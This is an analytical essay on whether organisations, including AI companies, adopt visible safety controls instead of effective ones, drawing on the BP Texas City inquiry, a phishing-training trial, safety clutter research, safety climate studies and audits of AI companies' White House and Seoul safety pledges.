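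Many safety scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks, for example by giving a model a fixed list of harmful requests. Another 33 search for new versions of familiar problems. Only two could reveal kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

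Most benchmarks also don't measure how serious a failure would be. In 79% of them, the main or only result is a simple rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real use. Suppose a model refuses 95% of each of two kinds of harmful request. If the first kind makes up 1 in 1,000 requests and the second 1 in 100,000, then in every two million requests the model answers 100 of the first kind and one of the second, though the rarer kind might still be more dangerous.

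Even a perfect refusal rate would give no information about the theft of model weights, just as Texas City's injury rate gave none about the pressure in a tower. But the review covers published benchmarks. It doesn't measure how much importance companies give them, and companies also run other tests.

Counts of research papers also show where effort goes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback, which means training models on people's judgements of their answers, and 24% were about interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. One paper was about deliberately creating misbehaving models to study, and none were about the risks of several AI systems interacting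 or about controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust.

Delaney and colleagues looked at three incentives for each kind of research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. Training with human feedback fits this account well because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. Its safety benefits may be hard to measure, but customers notice the improvement straight away.

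Interpretability fits this pattern less well, since much of its value for safety lies in future systems. Its large share may be partly because it is fairly harmless to publish, whereas some research on defeating a model's safeguards could help attackers. Researchers' interests may matter too, but Delaney and colleagues left people's values out of their analysis. The figures are more than two years old, and the field has grown quickly since. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

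Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at a larger set of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as medical advice, misinformation or persuasion. Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, because research on a product's harms could hurt sales or invite regulation.

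But the universities' share was only 6%, and universities don't sell chatbots, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. A better explanation for the universities is that their researchers also study what they can measure, and they lack the data that companies have. Companies can see how people use their products and what goes wrong, while outside researchers mostly have to work with public tests, incident databases and old or heavily summarised conversations.

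A company has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences against theft, so a lack of papers doesn't show a lack of work. Anyone who judges a company by its paper count risks repeating BP's mistake with injury rates.

The case that AI companies neglect what they can't measure is therefore weaker than the case against BP. None of these studies looked at how companies pay or promote their staff, and none measured unpublished safety work.

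It is also unclear how much the two kinds of work compete inside an AI company. Mostly different people write policies and secure servers, so a company can do more of one without doing less of the other. Some visible work may even help, as when executives agree to pay for better security after a test reveals a dangerous ability. The two seem most likely to compete for shared resources, such as executives' attention, computing power and time before a launch.

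### When starting with the easy controls is right

Up to a point, an organisation is right to start with easy controls. To prevent as much harm as possible on a limited budget, it should first buy the controls that remove the most risk per dollar, and these are often the cheap ones. Cheap controls also start working sooner. A company that left its chatbot unfiltered for three years while it built a secure data centre would allow a lot of avoidable harm.

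There are other good reasons to begin with easy controls. Monitoring can show which dangers are real before the company spends heavily on the wrong one. A hard control may become cheaper, or new technology may make it unnecessary. BP's work on personal safety was also worthwhile. The Baker Panel credits the company with significant improvement there, and fewer injured workers is a good result even if process safety doesn't improve.

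This argument no longer holds when the returns fall. Suppose misuse of a company's public service causes 8 units of harm a year. Each easy measure costs $1 million and removes half of the remaining harm, so the first four remove 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 units. A hard control against a separate danger costs $5 million and removes 6 units a year, or 1.2 per million dollars.

The company should buy two easy measures first and then the hard control, because a third easy measure would remove only 1 unit for its million dollars, while the hard control would remove 1.2 units per million. With $7 million, the company can buy all three and remove 12 units a year. Seven easy measures would cost the same and remove just under 8.

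A company may keep buying easy measures for too long because it can't buy a hard control in small pieces. With a budget of $2 million a year, it must save for two and a half years to afford the hard control. Two more easy measures would remove 1.5 units of harm straight away, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results will probably prefer them.

Uncertainty about the 6 units doesn't by itself change the order. If the hard control is equally likely to remove nothing or 12 units, it still removes 6 on average. Waiting is reasonable if better information will arrive soon, but not simply because the benefit is hard to prove.

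Besides money, easy controls can use up staff time and attention that could go to decisive work. In the two-task example, raising the reward for visible work from 0.5 to 1 adds two-thirds of a unit of visible work but removes a third of a unit of decisive work. Since a unit of decisive work is worth four times as much, the organisation loses twice as much value as it gains.

Something similar may have happened at BP. The Baker Panel found that head office had overloaded staff at its American refineries with well-meant initiatives. The panel thought this "initiative overload" may have harmed process safety, but it didn't measure the effect.

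The most serious problem with leaving hard controls until later is that some take years to prepare. In 2003, Texas City's managers proposed a five-year, $150 million programme to repair the refinery's infrastructure, and even that mostly left out the process units, where the explosion happened. With the invented figures, suppose the hard control takes three years to build and the danger it addresses will appear in three years. A company that starts now will be ready, but one that first spends two years on easy measures will be unprotected for two years and suffer 12 units of harm.

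An organisation can avoid this by starting the hard control at once and finishing the easy ones in the meantime. Even a well-run company would usually have the easy controls in place first, so that order is not a sign of neglect. Better evidence is when work on the hard controls began and whether it had enough staff and money to finish in time.

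## How a safety rule can be adopted without making anyone safer

An organisation can introduce a control on time, with enough staff and money, and still prevent no accidents. Suppose a delivery company requires its drivers to inspect their tyres every morning and sign a form. The rule fails if drivers sign without looking. It also fails if every driver checks carefully but the company's crashes are caused by tiredness rather than bad tyres.

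An organisation can adopt a safety policy but not carry it out, or carry it out without achieving the policy's purpose. Organisation researchers call the first policy–practice decoupling and the second means–ends decoupling (Bromley and Powell, 2012, *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*). People often call both "compliance theatre", but they need different remedies.

If people carry out a control on a share *p* of occasions, and it removes a share *e* of the risk when they do, the risk falls by *p* × *e*. A tyre check that would prevent half of all crashes, but that drivers do only a fifth of the time, removes 10% of the risk. So does a check that drivers always do but that prevents only a tenth of crashes. Stricter enforcement could raise the first check's benefit to 50%, but it wouldn't improve the second's because drivers already do that check every time.

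A supervisor can find out whether drivers check their tyres by watching them in the yard one morning. To find out whether the checks prevent crashes, the company needs crash records and something to compare them with. Staff at the Texas City refinery ticked off start-up steps they hadn't completed, which an inspector could have caught by watching. But an audit that only checks whether people follow a procedure can't reveal that the procedure doesn't work even when followed. AI companies' safety frameworks can also be audited this way.

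### How a structure comes to count as proof

The classic explanation for policy–practice decoupling comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argue that many departments, policies and job titles exist because society expects a well-run organisation to have them, rather than because the work requires them. They call these expectations myths. An organisation that meets them gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive.

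The expected structure may not suit the work, so the organisation displays it to outsiders and lets its staff carry on much as before. Close inspection would expose the gap between the structure and the work, so managers and outsiders tend to take it on trust that the structure is working.

American law gives companies a strong reason to adopt safety rules even when the rules make no one safer. A company can reduce or avoid liability in environmental, securities, employment and several other areas of law by showing that it has an "effective" internal compliance structure (Krawiec 2003, *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*).

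A company might respond to the threat of prosecution by writing a code of conduct, training its staff and opening a hotline, and an employee might still pay a bribe. The court can read the code and count the people who took the training, but it can't tell how many other bribes these measures prevented. If it accepts them as proof of effort, the company gets a lower penalty without showing that bribery fell. Other companies then have less reason to pay for anything more demanding. A law that requires a document, as New York City's does for automated hiring tools, can have a similar effect.

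Krawiec found little evidence that compliance structures reduce misconduct and some evidence that they don't, and concluded that they may be largely for show. Misconduct is hard to count, though, because the people involved hide it, and a compliance programme that works well might uncover more of it.

A gap between policy and practice doesn't prove bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination from head office, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

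### A trial of phishing training

Means–ends decoupling is harder to demonstrate because it requires a comparison group without the control. Few organisations will withhold a safety measure from some of their staff, but one American hospital system did so with its training on phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails at UC San Diego Health between January and October 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. Employees who clicked on a link saw an ordinary error page if they were in the control group and a training page if they were in one of the other four. The training was either general or about the email they had just received, and either plain text or an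 interactive exercise.

Over the whole trial, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The difference is statistically significant but small. An attacker may need only one click, and training reduces the number by about 17 for every 1,000 people who receive an email.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. These are the results for four of the ten emails:

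| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, across the four types of training |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login to an account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An attacker who switched from the Outlook email to the vacation email would gain about 290 clicks per 1,000 people, 17 times as many as the training prevented on average. After eight months, 56% of the staff had clicked on at least one link.

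The benefit was small partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw a training page, about 10% of recipients in a typical round. More than half of the visits to these pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. The hospital system had carried out its policy in full even though most of its staff had barely taken part in the training.

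The trial gives only weak support for making people finish the training. People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who started one and left, but that may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself probably helped somewhat, since people who finished the plain pages did no better than those who didn't. People who completed several plain sessions did worse, although only someone who keeps clicking can complete several.

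UC San Diego Health also requires a separate annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the dates at random, and it doesn't rule out a lasting benefit that everyone shared.

The trial measured clicks on fake emails at one organisation, not real break-ins. But its main result fits with an earlier trial that Ho and colleagues describe. Among 14,000 employees of another organisation, those with training clicked slightly more often than those without it.

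Many other studies have found that training improves what people know, but people can learn to recognise a phishing email and still click on one during a busy shift. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 157 studies from many industries, found that safety training had large effects on what people learned. Earlier research on security courses mostly measured quiz scores, which usually improved.

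Hospitals have other reasons to keep the training. The US health department recommends both the yearly course and monthly fake emails to medium and large healthcare organisations. Regulators and insurers often expect training too. A hospital that dropped both would save its staff some time but would have trouble explaining the decision after a break-in.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Researchers in Australia have studied the same problem on construction sites, in mines and at energy companies. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) use "safety work" for activities meant mainly to manage safety, such as audits, risk assessments and induction courses, and "the safety of work" for the actual prevention of injuries. They argue that because the safety of work is so hard to measure, organisations present evidence of safety work instead.

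In a talk to workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) named four things that directly affect whether someone gets hurt: the surroundings and equipment, the people nearby, the way the person does the task, and the tools. Safety work can help only by changing one of these. An induction course, for example, has to change what a worker knows, and that knowledge has to change how the worker does the job. Each step can fail, and there is little evidence on how often the whole sequence succeeds.

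Organisations also do safety work for reasons that have little to do with preventing a particular injury. Some of it reassures inspectors and clients, and some, such as opening a meeting with a short talk about safety, lets people show one another that they care. A lot of it keeps the management system running. Rae and Provan don't regard all of this as waste, because an organisation that couldn't convince others it was doing enough for safety might not be allowed to operate.

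A common safety practice is for workers to fill in a short checklist card, often called a "Take 5", before a task. Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, studied the cards at a large infrastructure project during alternating periods when managers enforced them, made them optional or banned them. They watched people work, interviewed them, and found no evidence that the cards improved planning, made workers more careful, taught them about hazards or helped managers keep track of dangers. Some workers thought the cards were useful, but only for other people or at other times.

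Havinga and colleagues suggest that organisations keep the cards because they ease anxiety and leave a record that may deflect blame after an accident. The study measured what people did and said, not injuries, which would have been too rare to compare over the periods studied. It is therefore good evidence that the cards didn't work in the ways their supporters expect, but weaker evidence that they prevented no injuries.

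In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020) recalled visiting a mine whose managers were proud that workers filled in hundreds of safety checklist cards a day. Provan and the managers went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had filled in both, on consecutive days, to report the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the boxes. This is one consultant's story, but it shows that the managers had counted the cards without reading them, and that reporting the hazard did not get it fixed.

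### Why clutter stays

Rae, Provan and other researchers introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make work safer. Clutter can build up when several forms ask for the same information, when a rule for dangerous jobs spreads to harmless ones, or when instructions become too detailed. Provan once found 26 pages of instructions for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

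Adding safety work is much easier than removing it. Every accident, audit and safety meeting can prompt an organisation to add a requirement, but hardly any routine event prompts it to drop one. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that after a serious accident, companies often impose a new rule well beyond the kind of work that caused the accident. Anyone who proposes dropping a form may seem not to care about safety, and managers worry about being blamed if an accident follows.

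Provan described a company whose drivers had to fill in a form with their route and planned breaks. The company later installed devices that showed every vehicle's location in real time, but kept the form. Nobody had asked whether it was still necessary. In *Decluttering Safety* (2025) by Lim, Lingard and colleagues, a contractor tells almost the same story, perhaps about the same company.

Companies sometimes respond to one useless document by adding another. An employers' representative told Lim and colleagues that written work instructions had grown to between 60 and 90 pages, so nobody read them. Companies then introduced Take 5 cards to cover the same hazards but kept the instructions.

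Safety staff are often badly placed to stop organizations adopting rules that make no one safer. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety staff concentrated on administrative and social tasks and often couldn't state the objective of what they were doing. The staff struggled to get physical changes made, and managers put other objectives ahead of their advice. A safety officer can add a form without a budget or anyone's permission, much as a hospital department can arrange training by itself.

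Research on safety clutter relies mostly on people's opinions. Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other organisations. For *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety specialists, and one researcher spent about 200 hours on 11 American building sites. These methods can show which tasks people consider useless and why, but they can't establish that a task is useless, because a worker who never has an accident can't tell which precautions prevented one.

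Provan goes further and argues that clutter makes organisations less safe, because it takes up time and workers learn to ignore safety rules. That is plausible, but Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that a direct link to serious injuries needs more evidence. Lim and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter.

Removing a safety practice may not always be right. Raheemy and colleagues distinguish practices that have little value in any form from useful ones that an organisation has designed or carried out badly. Provan's account of Take 5 cards suggests that they can be either. Some workers fill in a week's worth of cards on Sunday afternoon over a couple of beers, while some teams use the card to discuss the job and then change how they do it.

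### What safety culture studies measure

Many people would attribute the difference between those two groups of workers to safety culture, the habits and beliefs about risk that people in an organisation share. Researchers study it through interviews, observation and accident inquiries, but most of the numbers come from surveys of safety climate, which is how employees see their organisation's safety policies and practices. A typical survey asks workers how far they agree with statements such as "My supervisor would stop a job that was unsafe", and researchers average the answers for each team or site.

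Meta-analyses have linked better safety climates to fewer accidents and injuries. This link is fairly weak, and weaker than the link between safety climate and whether employees follow safety rules and volunteer for safety activities. A team's average score is more closely related to accidents than one person's opinion is. A weak link can still be useful for comparing hundreds of sites, but it is of little use for judging any one of them. If the correlation between climate scores and accident rates were 0.2, for instance, the scores would account for only 4% of the variation in accident rates.

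Another difficulty is that many studies asked employees about injuries that had happened before the survey. A low climate score might mean that a poor climate had led to injuries, or that the injuries had made employees think less of their managers. Studies that measured the climate first and counted accidents afterwards avoid this problem, and in one meta-analysis only these studies showed a relationship between climate and accidents that held across different settings.

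Most of the accidents in these studies are ordinary injuries, so a good score may predict the risk of an explosion no better than Texas City's injury rate did. Researchers rely mainly on inquiries to study disasters.

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted images of the wing to check for damage, but managers didn't pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

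The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found both kinds of decoupling at NASA. The rules required the mission's management team to meet every day, but it met only five times in 16 days. Safety representatives attended the meetings, as NASA intended, but they were passive, so worried engineers couldn't rely on them to raise concerns. The board also found that engineers in effect had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should normally have required proof that it was safe.

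Inquiries like this one explain in detail how a warning failed to reach the people who could act on it, but the investigators already know the outcome. Foam had hit the shuttle on many earlier flights that landed safely, and if the safety representatives were just as passive during those flights, no inquiry examined their behavior.

### Safety culture inside AI companies

There is much less evidence about AI companies. No frontier developer appears to have published a safety climate survey of its staff, and most of what outsiders know comes from former employees.

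In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling future, more capable AI systems. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The complaint about computing power is the most useful to outsiders because OpenAI could confirm or refute it with figures.

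People who left later had different complaints. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions, both at the company and in society. Sharma described pressure to set aside what matters most but no particular incident. The researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that month over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which Hitzig feared would give the company a reason to manipulate users. OpenAI's stated policy is that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

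Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, wrote that more people there worked on safety than outsiders assume. Most of them dealt with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to trick the models, and they did not publish much of their work.

These people chose to speak, and someone with a grievance has more reason to do so than someone who left for a better job. But other pressures discourage people from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. Current employees also have careers and shares to protect. A few accounts can reveal a problem worth investigating, but they can't show how common it is or whether one company's culture is better than another's.

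An anonymous annual climate survey, with results published for each team, would be cheap. If an outside body ran it, the company couldn't choose the questions or withhold a bad result. Such surveys predict accidents only weakly elsewhere, so this one would be most useful for establishing simple facts, such as whether staff know how to object to a release and whether anyone who objected suffered for it.

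### When symbols gain force

A safety role or policy that starts as a symbol can become effective later. If a company appoints a safety officer just to satisfy a regulator, that person still has a salary, a professional reputation and a reason to make the job matter. The officer's records may end up as evidence in court. Employees can quote a published policy to a manager who wants to ignore it.

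OpenAI's part-time Safety and Security Committee might look like a symbol, but according to its chair it has formally requested delays.

Some systematic evidence for this comes from another field, workplace diversity. The sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Programmes that made someone responsible for results, such as a committee or a full-time staff member, had broader effects, and training worked better alongside them. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so workplaces that made someone responsible may already have been more serious about change.

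*Culture follows structure*, from England's health safety investigator HSSIB, argues that staff who stay silent about danger are often responding sensibly to the system they work in, so the structure has to change first. It points to aviation, nuclear power and rail, where harm fell greatly after the industries built safety management into their formal organisation and regulators made this compulsory. Those industries also improved their equipment over the same decades, so the structural changes don't explain the whole reduction.

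Compulsory structures can also become the kind of paperwork that Rae and Provan describe. A structure seems more likely to have an effect if the person in charge of it can get information and reach someone with the power to act, and if outsiders keep asking about results. In the bribery example, a court that checks only whether the hotline exists will reduce the company's penalty. If the court reads the hotline log, it may find that an employee reported the bribes a year earlier and nobody called back, which could hurt the company.

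## Which voluntary pledges AI companies carried out

A public promise makes decoupling easier to detect because it records what a company said it would do. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report faults. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The pledges included no penalties for breaking them, and nobody set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept them.

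### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the promises. They scored each of the 16 companies using evidence the company had published by 31 December 2024, for a total of 480 scores. Some companies have published much more since then, which the scores don't reflect.

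The companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The next-lowest companies scored 37%.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (76%), compared with about half if they had guessed at random. The whole team settled the other 117, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

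Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for this pledge because it worked with two child protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Publishing and joining scored highest

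The table lists some of the indicators and how many companies met each one. The three rows on model weights leave out Palantir, which got those points automatically because Wang and colleagues didn't consider it a frontier developer.

| What the company had to show | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Describes what its model can do | 16 |
| Belongs to an information-sharing forum | 16 |
| States what people should not use the model for | 15 |
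| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Has outsiders red-team its models | 8 |
| Red-teams its models internally | 7 |
| Includes AI in an existing bug bounty scheme | 7 |
| Publishes safety evaluations | 5 |
| Protects model weights with specific security practices | 4 |
| Limits access to weights to staff who need it | 3 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
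| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

All 16 companies belonged to an information-sharing forum because all had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by a government agency. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether members shared anything sensitive there. Only seven companies belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, under agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Joining a consortium commits a company to very little, but if a company lets the government test its models, the testers may find a problem just before a launch.

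The promise to publish reports shows a similar pattern. Every company described its model's abilities, which also advertises the model. Only five published safety evaluations, and only five published results from adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These tests cost money, and the results may be embarrassing.

Few companies showed that they had given safety staff real authority. Google and Inflection received the point for empowering trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a company's products, because they had made those teams' assessments part of their pre-launch process. OpenAI did not receive it because Wang and colleagues found no mention of a trust and safety team. The indicator did not count OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

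The scoring is also why more companies appear to use outside red-teamers than to red-team their own models. Scale AI got the point for outside testing by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises but got no point for internal testing, because it hadn't shown that the exercises covered the right risks.

### Two figures for weight security

Weight security had the lowest average of the eight promises, but Wang and colleagues report that average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results section.

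The promise has three indicators, so 16 companies could earn 48 points between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Amazon and Google earned one each, for a total of eight. Palantir's three automatic points bring the total to 11. The average therefore depends on how one treats Palantir:

| Treatment of Palantir | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks | 11/48 | 22.9% |
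| Zero | 8/48 | 16.7% |
| Left out | 8/45 | 17.8% |

The published scores add up to 11 points, or 22.9%, but Palantir received three of those points automatically, and they reveal nothing about any company's security. The 17% figure therefore better describes what companies disclosed, and leaving Palantir out gives nearly the same result. Wang and colleagues also write that 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, which is true only if Palantir's automatic points don't count.

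Anthropic was the only company to describe an insider-threat programme, which is meant to catch staff who might steal or leak model weights. A thief with a staff login can get past many defences against outsiders, so this is a large gap if the other companies really had none.

### Secrecy or neglect?

The other companies may have had good security without disclosing it. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone. Publishing every detail of a security system would also help attackers.

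Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so other companies could probably disclose more without putting their weights at risk. For instance, Anthropic's policy indicated that it had an insider-threat programme, and knowing that alone would hardly help someone steal the weights.

This is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that the silent companies had poor security.

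Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for some of the other low scores. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults, works only if outsiders know about it. Yet companies averaged just 34.4% on the promise covering bounties and other outside reporting, and eight scored zero. The companies had also explicitly promised to report their safety evaluations, except for details too dangerous to publish, but 11 of the 16 got no point for this.

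In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, and they could mention unpublished work. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting. Their own scores largely agree with her findings.

Companies' accounts of their own progress also need checking. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a bug bounty scheme that didn't clearly cover its AI systems.

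### Results that don't fit

Bug bounties don't fit well with the claim that companies adopt the easy controls first. They are fairly cheap, outsiders can see them, and they don't restrict what managers can release. But only four companies had set up new bounties or prizes for reporting problems with their AI, and only seven had extended an existing scheme to cover it.

One possible explanation is that a bounty pays strangers to find faults that the company then has to fix. Wang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that company policies discourage outside researchers, who may fear legal action. Both are plausible, but neither justifies reclassifying bounties as a hard control after the fact.

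Helping citizens understand AI looks even easier, but no company earned the point for it. This may be partly because the scoring was strict. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and left out its nature, limitations and impact.

Watermarking fits the pattern poorly for the opposite reason, because it takes real engineering work and still had the highest average score, 92.2%. Companies that made no images or audio got the points automatically, which accounts for much of that average. The eight companies that did make them averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other pledge. Even this figure includes some automatic points, such as one Amazon got for audio because its Nova models didn't produce any.

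Six of those eight companies sat on the steering committee of the same standards coalition, so they could share some of the work. Watermarking is also visible to outsiders and doesn't limit which models a company can release. The result is therefore evidence against cost as the main explanation, but it is consistent with companies preferring measures that are visible and leave them discretion.

Results also varied by type of company. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

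Both groups of signatories had at least 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group did better because its business practices already matched the promises more closely. If so, companies earned some of these points for things they would have done anyway. The study didn't compare signatories with companies that signed nothing, so it can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior.

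### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, nine of which had also signed the White House promises, made a promise that was much easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, 2024). The framework had to specify when a risk would become intolerable and what the company would do if a model reached that point.

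Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the deadline, as MLex (2025) reported on 7 February, bringing the total to 20.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies after the deadline. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, described the same results as six companies fully meeting the promise, four partly meeting it and six falling short.

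This suggests that ten of the 16 had published some kind of framework by the deadline. A March 2025 count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is consistent with that. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies' frameworks, one of which was still a draft. Ten of the companies were original signatories, and the other two were Nvidia and Magic.

The deadline seems to have helped. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Since METR had already counted 12 by March, most of those must have appeared within weeks of the Paris summit. However, the governments that had secured the promise did little to follow it up at the summit, where the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had made it, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

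The number then stopped rising, and in December 2025 METR still counted 12 of the 20 signatories (60%). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a narrower framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. The other five signatories missing from METR's count are based outside China.

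The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and covered only nine developers, seven of which had signed in Seoul. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had not. The last full count remains 12 of 20, and the index shows no sign of change among these seven.

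A framework is one of the easiest controls a company can adopt, so these gaps are further evidence against the claim. Mistral and Z.ai had signed two years earlier and missed the deadline by almost 16 months. Some signatories may have felt the promise hardly applied to them, because the text defines frontier AI as systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. Others may have expected little credit for publishing a framework, or little blame for not publishing one. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published theirs, which suggests that scrutiny of the best-known companies matters.

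The record of the ten companies that eventually made both the White House and the Seoul promises further supports the claim. Eight of them had published a framework by March 2025, but by the end of 2024 only five had disclosed anything that counted towards weight security, and only one had described an insider-threat programme. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia published frameworks after scoring zero on weight security.

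The first promise is easier to check, though, because a company fulfils it by publishing a document and can fulfil the second without publishing anything. Disclosure has also improved. By December 2025, 11 of the 12 frameworks included measures to protect model weights, so a repeat of the White House study would probably give higher security scores. But a published plan doesn't prove that the protection exists, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many of the commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them.

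### The other Seoul promises

The companies also promised in Seoul to carry out their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented by June 2026, meaning that most of the safeguards were in operation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to a survey, not on an independent inspection.

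The institute also asked seven outside experts to grade the companies. Their grades for the safety frameworks of the seven Seoul signatories ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for Mistral. These grades depend partly on the index designers' values. For example, one indicator in another part of the index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The record of what each company has published is less open to dispute.

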